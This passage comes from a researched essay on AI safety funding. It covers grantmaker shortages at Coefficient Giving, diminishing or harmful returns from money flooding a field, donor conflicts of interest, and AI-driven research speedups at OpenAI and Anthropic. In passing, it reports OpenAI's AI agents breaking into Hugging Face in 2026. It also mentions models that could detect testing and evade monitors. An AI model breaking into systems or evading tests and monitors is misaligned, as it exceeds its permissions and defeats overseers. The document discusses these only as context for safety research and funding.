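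In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for at least ten more grantmakers and senior generalists and wrote that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding". Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI policy, said that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. He expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few people had applied.

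Mendel says Coefficient Giving has few candidates partly because the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. When Coefficient Giving offered him his job, no other candidates remained. AI companies also compete for the same people, and Coefficient Giving says some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year there. It is considering better pay but won't match what the companies pay.

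Paying grantmakers much more might be worthwhile. A grantmaker paid $1 million a year to give out $30 million would add about 3% to the cost of the grants. If the money would otherwise sit unspent for a year, and the delay would reduce its value by more than 3%, the salary would be worth paying. But as in the earlier hiring example, high pay also attracts people who only seem to have good judgement, and a bad grantmaker can waste far more than their salary.

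Nearly everyone who describes this staff shortage is either hiring to fill it or depends on an organisation that is. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, warns that the new money might take years to spend, and discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Still, the claim has a fairly good record. In 2023, *New roles on my team* predicted that more staff could at least double the technical grants, and by 2025 those grants had grown about sixfold.

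Spending depends on more than the number of staff, however. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September, it was on course to nearly triple. New hires can hardly explain all of that growth. Coefficient had also shortened its investigations and begun requiring only one person besides the investigator to approve a typical grant. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first talking to him about setting up an institute. Grants also became larger, and a $20 million grant doesn't take twenty times as long to investigate as a $1 million one. Coefficient still names staff time as its main limit, but staff time evidently restricted its giving much less than it seemed to in spring.

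### Why not give more to existing groups?

The writer Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of staff could explain why money was going unspent. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards. They were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study how AI models behave and what they can do; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered them as quick examples, not a worked-out plan.

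He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings people in to investigate for a month or two and then hand out millions of dollars. Alexander has sometimes been one of them. He argued that either such short investigations choose good grants, in which case Coefficient could do the same, or they don't, in which case the Fund does more harm than good and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that a group can be short of money even when Coefficient thinks well of it. The group may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on one. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Or it may be able to do some good with more money, but not as much as Coefficient requires. He added that the Fund mostly answers applications, whereas his own team increasingly works out which project is missing and then looks for someone to run it, which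 takes far more time per grant.

This does answer Alexander's dilemma, because a grant can do good and still fall short of a funder's minimum. But a minimum standard is not the same as a staff shortage, and the shortage should affect where the funder sets the minimum. Suppose Coefficient requires 10 units of good per $1,000, and a group it already knows offers 8. Turning the group down makes sense if the money will soon go to something worth 10. If the money would instead sit unspent for a year, and the delay would reduce what it can achieve by 30%, the later grant would be worth only 7, so Coefficient should fund the group now.

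Coefficient says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It has also begun to give its existing grantees much more. Redwood's new funding comes less than a year after a $36 million grant, described in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Few people could have done that work at short notice, and Redwood had such people because a donor had already funded it.

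Other funders are trying to spread the work of judging projects among more people. Lightcone Commons lets donors rely on evaluators with a track record and share the cost of a project with other donors, who don't have to promise money in advance. It decided on its first round of grants in autumn 2026.

### What happened when the grants tripled

Mendel's post also contains the most direct evidence on marginal returns in this field. Over about a year, the technical team tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, and it thinks the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, an extra dollar achieved about as much as the average dollar, which implies an elasticity close to 1.

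If the best projects had been funded first, and their value followed a Pareto tail with an α of 1.5, tripling the money would have multiplied the total value by 3^(1/3), or about 1.4. Average impact per dollar should then have fallen by about half, which the team would probably have noticed.

One explanation is that the new staff opened up areas where nobody had yet funded the best projects. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. If each grantmaker covers a separate area, each can start with the best projects in it. New areas will eventually run out, but the same colleague thought that several of similar size still lacked a grantmaker.

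The projects available to fund may also have improved. Berger writes that better AI models made safety experiments more informative in early 2025. Returns could have been falling with each extra dollar while the field as a whole became a better investment, and the two effects would be hard to tell apart.

A larger problem is that the grantmakers assessed their own grants, in a post meant to recruit more grantmakers. Much of the research was unfinished, so they could compare only what they expected from the projects. The team had also grown to just three investigators, so one very good recruit could explain the result. Coefficient could run a better test cheaply by removing the dates from a sample of proposals it funded in 2024 and 2025, mixing them, and asking outside researchers to rank them. If the later proposals ranked as high as the earlier ones, that would be good evidence that the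 extra money bought equally promising work.

### From open calls to recruiting founders

Grantmakers also need projects to fund. Some time before the recent growth, Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation had too few grantmakers but had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. This fits the view that good uses for extra money soon run out.

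Funders can prompt proposals that nobody would otherwise have written by describing the research they want. If they wait for finished proposals, they see only part of what researchers could do. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed the kinds of research it wanted, set aside about $40 million for the next five months and offered substantially more if the applications were good enough. The call helped to more than triple technical giving that year.

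Mendel's best example started with a request for $10,000 for computing. He encouraged the applicant to plan something bigger, and after several conversations he made a $1 million grant. It led to Theorem, a company that develops mathematical checks on software. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the money. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme, though this mainly shows that investors expect profits. It is too early to say how much the company will do for AI safety.

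Coefficient Giving now relies more on recruiting people to start organisations, and its AI policy team closed an open call to free up time for this. Through *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, Coefficient looks for founders using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. It is still short of people to read submissions, however. It says it doesn't expect to answer every one and automatically filters out those its systems identify as AI-generated. Other funders still run ordinary open calls. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do, and the first application should take less than an hour.

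New organisations take much more staff time per dollar at first, but they may be able to use far more money later. Open Philanthropy's first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project run by students. MATS had no permanent full-time staff for its first official cohort of five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. Berger uses this to argue for early bets, and it is a good example, but he chose it because it worked. An estimate of the return on such grants would also have to include the small projects from 2019 that failed.

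### Are these the right projects?

A funder can support many respectable projects and still miss the few questions that matter most. Some alignment researchers complain that jobs and grants favour modest work with quick results. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that they could easily think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for more ambitious research, meaning mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a year, and about a quarter the size of Coefficient's technical grants in 2025. The grantmaker did not claim that this was enough and wanted to spend more.

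Such work is hard to judge because it may produce nothing measurable for years. One sceptic guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate the proposals, and that many of them prefer their own approach. Another critic, after three calls with Coefficient, concluded that most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. He thought one more grantmaker with that understanding could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money.

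If he is right, Mendel's result is less reassuring than it looks. Impact per dollar could be constant because the team was equally far from the best questions at both budgets. The $160 million for Resolution and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute are much larger investments in rigorous and mathematical work, but it will take years to find out whether the researchers they fund reach those questions.

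### Researchers and their managers

According to Berger, the main limit on technical safety work used to be a lack of useful research approaches. He thought it had become money and talent by early 2025. *Project Tailwind* now calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress".

AI safety research has no shortage of beginners. MATS, a training programme, admits 4–7% of applicants, so a cohort of 100 implies between 1,400 and 2,500 applications. It also reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, though some would have done so without the programme, since people selected from so many applicants tend to be able and determined.

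Experienced people are harder to find. Muehlhauser says his team can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more managers. Training programmes have a similar problem, because new researchers need supervisors. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, received $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Its staff doubled in six months, and it planned to double again in the next six. An organisation growing at that rate soon has more newcomers than people who can train them.

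A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before the value of what it funds falls sharply. If a technical AI safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the 600 researchers working in 2025 would cost $300 million a year, and spending $1 billion a year would require 2,000. The number of researchers grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 in a little over five years.

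Funders can spend faster by giving more money per researcher, and Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Computing is the easier of the two to buy quickly. Its value compared with another researcher depends on the project, since an experiment that trains many models may need a lot of computing and a mathematician may hardly use any.

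Uncertainty about future funding is another reason to hire slowly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund had greatly increased the money for AI safety, and people had left their jobs to start projects that relied on it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's older donors, as well as the new ones, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Hiring fifty people on a one-year grant is risky for a director, and a promise of three years' funding would reduce that risk.

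### Government and company programmes

Funders other than the usual charities have also attracted many applicants. In December 2023, OpenAI launched Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It received about 2,700 applications and funded 50 of them, with a median award of $150,000. More than half of the money went to universities.

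OpenAI's grant programme accepted fewer than 2% of applications, which shows that researchers will apply for such funding but doesn't show how many of the rejected projects deserved it. If one in ten did, funding them at the average award of about $200,000 would have cost another $53 million. Recipients have since credited the programme in published papers, but papers alone don't prove progress. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants in May 2024, before most of the projects could have produced much, so the people best placed to use the results were no longer working together.

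The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is larger. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, partly through a contribution from OpenAI. Its first round received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects in eight countries. It accepted about one in thirteen applications, a much higher share than OpenAI did. Most of this research is too recent to judge.

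Companies can also give access to their systems. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service to people who study the safety of models that anyone can download. The credits help researchers who already have a salary, but they can't be used to pay one.

Public and charitable programmes compete for some of the same people. Berger said in an interview that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep staff. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at the British institute.

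### Spending the money outside research

Some people conclude that most of the money for AI safety should go to something other than research. The Counterfactual, a newsletter on AI safety, argues that a field of a few thousand people can't absorb billions of dollars for research, but that the media and politics can. A presidential campaign has cost $1.1 billion, and a blockbuster film costs $200–300 million to make and market. The newsletter also argues that companies can ignore every advance in safety research unless the law requires them to use it.

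The second argument is better, but overstated. Companies have their own reasons to adopt methods that make their products more reliable, and a law can only require methods that exist. Requiring every AI agent to have a monitor does little good if monitors miss most of the important problems. Legislation and research make each other more valuable, which is a reason to fund both.

The first argument confuses the ability to spend money with the return on it. Anyone can buy a billion dollars' worth of advertising in a few months, whether or not the last hundred million achieves much. The Counterfactual's own example is discouraging. *The AI Doc*, a film about AI risk with an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews, sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States, while *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about social media, reached 100 million households. The newsletter attributes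 the difference to distribution and recommends making films for streaming services from the start. That would probably help, but Sornette and Zajdenweber used films to show how heavy a tail can be. A donor who moves from research to films still depends on rare successes that are hard to pick in advance.

The political part of the case has also quickly become outdated. The Counterfactual contrasts the $105 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 from one of the main safety groups. By October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described campaign groups that favour AI safety as a major funding force. Leading the Future, an industry-backed group which started with more than $100 million, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. An additional dollar for safety campaigns therefore probably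 achieves less than it did when very few people were giving.

American law also limits this route. Charitable foundations may not pay for election campaigns, and the law severely restricts their support for lobbying. Individual donors can spend their own money on politics, but a large part of the new AI wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation or will pass through other charities. Charities may fund journalism and films. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that one nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI, with a budget about a sixteenth the size of the grant to Resolution.

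## Can a flood of money make a field worse?

Some critics argue that past some point, extra money lowers a field's total progress instead of just adding less to it. Sobkowicz recalls an early version of this idea, a satirical story from 1948 in which the physicist Leo Szilard explained how to slow science down. In Szilard's plan, a rich man would endow a foundation that gives generous grants, take the best scientists out of their laboratories to sit on its committees, and let everyone else turn to safe topics that would please those committees.

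### How weak work could crowd out good work

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a modern version of this argument in 2023, in the comments on his post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. When someone asked why so few people were lobbying governments to fund alignment research, he replied that, given a choice between public funding and none, "I'd take a lack of funding". Another commenter asked him to imagine $100 billion a year, and he described what he thought would happen.

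The money would draw in people whose projects were about alignment in name only, and they would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Wentworth argues that the ideas that spread in a field are the ones its typical members find convincing, whatever the best members think. He calls this the median researcher problem. His example is psychology, where many famous findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. The findings had spread because the typical psychologist couldn't see that the statistics were bad, even though the best ones could. In alignment, typical researchers would come to define success, and grants would then go to more work like theirs.

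Most newcomers would learn from weak work, and officials who consulted a random expert would usually get bad advice. Good researchers would suffer as well, because they would have trouble finding each other. Wentworth compares this with the tale of a farmer who ties a ribbon to the tree where a leprechaun has buried his gold, then goes home for a shovel. The leprechaun has promised not to remove the ribbon, so he ties ribbons to all the other trees in the forest.

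Wentworth was confident that $100 billion would achieve at most a tenth of what it would if progress grew in proportion to funding. He was much less certain that total progress would fall, unless one also counts the risk of making AI more powerful. The sum is about 55 times what charities expect to give to AI safety in 2026, so a tenfold reduction would still leave more than five times the progress.

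A hypothetical field shows the difference between money that is wasted and money that does harm. In this field, half of a good researcher's progress comes from her own ideas, and the other half depends on the share of her reading that is good. Weak researchers contribute nothing, and everyone chooses what to read at random.

progress = good researchers × (0.5 + 0.5 × good share of the field)

| | Good researchers | Weak researchers | Good share | Progress |
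|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the money | 100 | 100 | 50% | 75 |
| Money attracts 50 good and 1,250 weak | 150 | 1,350 | 10% | 82.5 |
| Money attracts 20 good and 980 weak | 120 | 1,080 | 10% | 66 |

The first flood of money adds 1,300 people but raises progress by only 10%, so most of it is wasted. The second slows progress, even though it brings in 20 more good researchers. This harm disappears if good researchers know whose work to read, because they then lose no time to weak papers.

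### Does the typical researcher set the standard?

Wentworth restated his claim about typical researchers in *The median researcher problem*, and several readers disagreed. Laboratory heads decide what their staff work on, and one reader guessed that about 20% of researchers have 80% of the influence. Others blamed incentives. One remembered a researcher admitting, before the failed replications became news, that most work in the field had weak foundations but that this was how things were done. A warning that journals were leaving out negative results dates from the late 1950s.

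This difference matters to a funder because hiring more typical researchers makes the problem worse if they can't recognise bad work. If they recognise it but keep quiet because speaking up would hurt their careers, money can help, for example by paying for replications or for jobs that don't depend on the number of papers. The psychology example fits both explanations. Wentworth says his belief comes mostly from watching how people decide which research to pass on to others.

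### Fields with a reliable test

Wentworth argues that alignment is especially vulnerable because it lacks a good ground-truth signal, an outside check on whether a result is right or useful. He thinks plenty of useless cancer research gets funded too, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments help. Nobody can run an equivalent trial on a method for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's.

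Other commenters named large fields that still make progress, such as machine learning, which receives a lot of public money. Machine learning has very clear tests. Neural networks were out of fashion when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. It won easily, and other researchers took up the method.

In another reply, a commenter pointed to France, which pays for an unusually large number of permanent academic posts. By the commenter's count, French mathematicians had won 13 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States, which has about five times as many people. This is a good answer to the claim that public money spoils research, but not to the point about tests, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line. An alignment paper may contain a valid proof that has no bearing on real AI systems.

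But a weak signal doesn't always ruin a field. Planetary scientists get little evidence, from occasional spacecraft, and their field is sound. One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that this is because hardly anyone demands quick answers from them, whereas a new finding in psychology or nutrition can make its discoverer rich. AI safety is more like nutrition in this respect, since companies, governments and donors all want answers soon.

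Parts of alignment do get feedback. For example, researchers can train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether a monitoring method catches it. Wentworth answered that the danger lies in the parts without feedback, because people don't particularly need research to stop a problem they can see coming. That goes too far, since doctors can see a tumour and still need research to treat it, and AI companies release models with faults they have already documented.

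His worry about which problems researchers will choose is more convincing. He accepts that testable research, such as interpretability, can lay a foundation for the hard parts. But researchers who need results may all choose problems that are easy to test, and a method that passes every test on today's models could fail on a system that can detect when it is being tested. More money for empirical work therefore carries less risk of harm than more money for theory, but it could leave the hardest questions as neglected as before.

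### Looking good to funders

In *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant raised a related worry, writing that "spending a lot of money on something is applying optimization pressure". If funders can't say exactly what they want, applicants will become good at whatever impresses them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

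Another participant thought scarce money was worse. If 1,000 people want to do safety research, funding 900 of them instead of 100 cuts the number of rejected applicants from 900 to 100, which matters if each rejection makes an applicant more inclined to propose whatever seems popular. A researcher in the same discussion described this kind of pressure. He thought teaching materials and mentoring might be the most important things he could do for the field, but he avoided large projects of that kind because funders rewarded research results.

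The argument about rejections rests on the assumption that the same 1,000 people apply however much money there is. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes early 2022, when donors connected with effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, suddenly had far more to give. People were telling each other online that pretending to care about a cause was enough to get a grant, and one fellowship offered $50,000 with no strings attached. So generous funding makes sincere applicants more honest but also attracts insincere ones. One remedy from the discussion is to pay less than industry does, which discourages people who only want money but also makes it harder to hire experts who have other offers.

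Some participants would fund more people and let everyone ignore the mediocre results. Others replied that there is no reliable way to tell which alignment results are mediocre. People usually judge them by votes on specialist forums and praise from well-known researchers, and applicants have a strong incentive to seek both.

The short-lived FTX funding was a small trial of this approach. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought it had probably paid for some projects that nobody should have funded, but also for some very good ones whose founders lacked connections or wrote poor applications. Nobody seems to have counted either kind. Much of the damage people describe came when the funding suddenly ended, which left more applicants competing for less money.

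### Citations in large fields

The best-known evidence that growth can slow a field's progress comes from citations. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They argued that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers fall back on the famous ones, and new ideas face so much competition that none gets enough attention to spread.

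Citation patterns matched these predictions. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's list and the next rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000 (1 means no change in the ranking).

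Chu and Evans also used an index of how far a paper displaces earlier work:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. A high score suggests that researchers no longer need the older work. Papers in the top 5% on this index became a much smaller share of the total as fields grew, but multiplying that share by the size of the field gives a less discouraging result.

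| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers rises about fourfold with the first tenfold growth in the field and by two thirds with the second. Returns diminish steeply, but there is no sign yet of harm. The number would fall only if the share of papers that are highly disruptive dropped more than tenfold while the field grew tenfold. The share dropped 2.4-fold in the first step and sixfold in the second, so an even larger field might reach that point. Technical AI safety is far smaller. If its roughly 600 researchers each wrote two papers a year, the field would be close to the first row of the table.

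The comparison also doesn't prove that size is the cause. Large fields tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on good foundations. In their supplement, Chu and Evans adjust for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, compared with about 0.25 without these adjustments. They say they can't rule out other explanations.

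Random variation in citation counts may explain some of the remaining effect. A paper with nine citations a year can easily gain or lose three by chance, which reshuffles the ranking in a small field. A paper with 900 varies by only about 30, so the ranking in a large field is steadier even if ideas change just as fast. A field can also progress while its ranking stays stable. The most-cited paper in molecular biology since 1982 describes a way to measure protein, and Chu and Evans agree that the field has hardly been stagnant.

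Their explanation also differs from Wentworth's, because overloaded readers would be a problem even if every new paper were excellent. The citation patterns fit overload better than bad training. Established scientists cited famous papers more often as their field grew, and the field's current size mattered far more than its size when they entered it.

### Later tests

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies of whether new work displaces old work less than it used to. Most found a decline, including some that used patent text or product similarity instead of citations. Three of the five researchers also wrote the 2023 paper that made the decline famous, so they are defending their own result.

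Critics have found weaknesses in the index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) notes that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, while the average size of the score in its sample is only 0.032. A few old papers with missing reference lists could therefore make the past look more disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding of a decline against this objection. Another team found hardly any trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors, although the steepest fall came earlier.

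Longer reference lists cause a similar problem, because they make a later paper more likely to also cite something on the list. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average list at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022. The number of accepted papers grew about fiftyfold over roughly the same period, which the paper says makes good work harder to find.

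Most of these studies follow science over time, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of size. AI is a particularly difficult case for the theory. One study in the inventory found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while the field was expanding very fast, but another found that AI patents became less disruptive. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) reports that its measure of research quality fell as the number of AI conference papers rose in most subfields, though the pattern was not clear in the theory subfield. It had only ten yearly figures for each subfield, and any two quantities that both trend for ten years will be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

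*Innovation by Displacement* (2025), which covers 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, has the most useful figure for telling whether extra papers are merely wasteful or do harm. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total grew rapidly. Taken at face value, this means the extra papers added almost no highly disruptive work, but didn't reduce it either, as a harmful flood should have. The figure can't show what would have happened with fewer papers, since good ideas may have become harder to find over the same period.

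### What harm would look like in AI safety

If extra money is only being wasted, the number of important safety results should level off while spending keeps rising, and the people who were already doing good work should carry on as before. If the money is doing harm, their work should suffer. A funder could pick 50 researchers who were productive before the money arrived and ask outside judges to rate their papers from before and after, with the dates removed. A drop in quality would suggest harm, particularly if it was larger among researchers whose areas had grown most. Another worrying sign would be strong groups taking longer to notice each other's best results.

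Computer science offers a partial comparison. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that new authors account for nearly all the growth in papers. Because newcomers publish less, average output barely changed, but authors who stayed in the field increased theirs by more than 40%. The newcomers evidently didn't slow established researchers down, at least in the number of papers they wrote.

In AI safety, the limited evidence so far suggests that more money hasn't made the field worse. Coefficient Giving's technical team thought its grants were about as good after they tripled. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, but the programme still rejects nearly all applicants, so the surge in applications hasn't produced a similar surge in researchers. However, *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 essay, says that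 the most ambitious technical research programmes have largely not succeeded. That could be because money was wasted or because the problems are hard, and it isn't evidence that the field would have done better with less money.

### Money that speeds up AI

Safety funding can also do harm outside the field. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models better behaved, but also much more useful and easier to sell.

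The most disputed grant is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI in 2017, partly in exchange for a seat on its board. Fowler argues in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* that it bought little lasting influence, since the board later failed to remove Sam Altman, and that it encouraged people to work at OpenAI. Participants in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* disagreed about how much such grants sped AI up. One thought the effect was far more than 0.001%, which is about an hour over ten years of development. Another discussed a figure of 0.1%, which is less than four days over the same period. A third thought the staff who joined OpenAI mattered much more than the money, which seems likely, since the company went on to raise billions elsewhere.

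### Donors with a stake in the answer

Much of the new money will come from people whose wealth depends on AI companies, and some research or advocacy could reduce that wealth. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* gives the example of campaigns to pause AI development. Without being told to, charities may avoid the subject to protect future grants, and grantmakers may stop recommending such campaigns even to clients with no stake in AI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post, compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the bodies meant to oversee it.

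This could make a field worse by drawing researchers towards questions whose answers suit the donors, even if the quality of individual papers doesn't fall. So far critics have mostly predicted this rather than documented it. Donors can reduce the conflict of interest by giving away their shares, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did with their stake in Anthropic. The same commenter suggests that charities should at least find out how much of their funding comes from people with large AI holdings. If charities published the figures, anyone could check whether groups that rely on such donors are less likely to criticise the companies those donors hold shares in.

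## Does paying for AI researchers change the answer?

Human researchers take years to train and rarely want to change fields. A funder can rent an AI system by the hour and run a thousand copies of it at once. If AI can do the research, a funder with a lot of money no longer has to wait for human researchers.

Mathematics is the clearest case so far. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI therefore posted results on about 9% of the problems.

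### Why mathematics suits AI

An attempt at a proof takes little computing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the October results took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. If every attempt took that long, one machine would have needed 16 months for all 4,000, but 4,000 machines could have finished in three hours.

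An earlier release gives some idea of the price. In summer 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz) quotes the company's estimate that the model's work would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. That could be the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) reads it as the cost of each, and points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve.

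The October figures roughly fill that gap. At $2,000 a problem, 4,000 problems would cost $8 million, or about $21,500 per problem on which the model made progress. That is just over 1% of a standard NIH grant. If the $2,000 covered all ten problems, the figure falls to about $2,150. Both estimates exclude the cost of developing the model, and the October problems may have needed more or less work than the earlier ones.

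Proofs are also unusually easy to check. About 45% of the October papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof and rejects it if anything is missing (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). A person still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. The other 400 or so manuscripts need expert readers, and OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because of a sign error.

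Choosing projects is much easier when attempts are cheap and results can be checked reliably. A funder does not need to know which of 4,000 problems will be solved if it can afford to try them all and recognise the successes afterwards. A 9% success rate, which would be alarming for grants of $1.7 million, hardly matters when a failure costs $2,000.

Not all the successes are equally important. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asks mathematicians to sort open problems by significance. At least some of the AI results matter to specialists. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes of the problems in the summer release, "I feel their importance in my bones". He had spent a couple of years on one of them as a graduate student.

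The effect of spending ten times as much is less clear. If the model had the same 9.3% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, ten attempts at each would solve 62% of them, almost seven times as many as one attempt. But if it had a 93% chance per attempt on 10% of the problems and no chance on the rest, one attempt would still solve 9.3%, while ten would solve only 10%. OpenAI could find out which case is closer to the truth by running the model again on a few hundred of the problems it failed to solve.

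Mathematicians also supplied the problems, many of which had been open for years. Few other fields have thousands of precisely stated, unanswered questions. People still have work to do after the problems are solved. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

### A faster AI company

The best evidence on whether AI can speed up a whole research programme, rather than one part such as proving theorems, comes from AI companies, which use their own models to build the next ones. Over 11 weeks in 2026, a small team from METR studied internal data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that since October 2025 the company's models have improved on well-specified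 tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

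METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. He adds that the released models alone would fit a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old rate of progress, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

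A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find more efficient methods. If only the second part speeds up, it has to go two to three times as fast to double the total.
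2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, labour must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

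Anthropic's employees informally estimate that they work about twelve times as fast. Cotra regards her own figure as very uncertain, and the employees' impressions are weak support for it.

### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

Cotra's tenfold increase means that each researcher gets through ten days of work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Economists often write the effective labour of N people as

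effective labour = N^λ

where λ is below 1 if crowding wastes effort. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers do the work of about 3.2, and matching a tenfold rise in speed takes a hundred times as many. In the pure search for one lucky insight described earlier, λ would be 1. Nobody has a reliable value for research in general. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

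An AI model that thinks faster speeds up the work, while running more copies of it raises the number of researchers, N, though crowding offsets some of that gain. Paying for a thousand copies should therefore yield less than a thousand times the progress.

The copies also need something to experiment with. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But the company uses other computing power to test research ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably increased this in line with the help it got from AI. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

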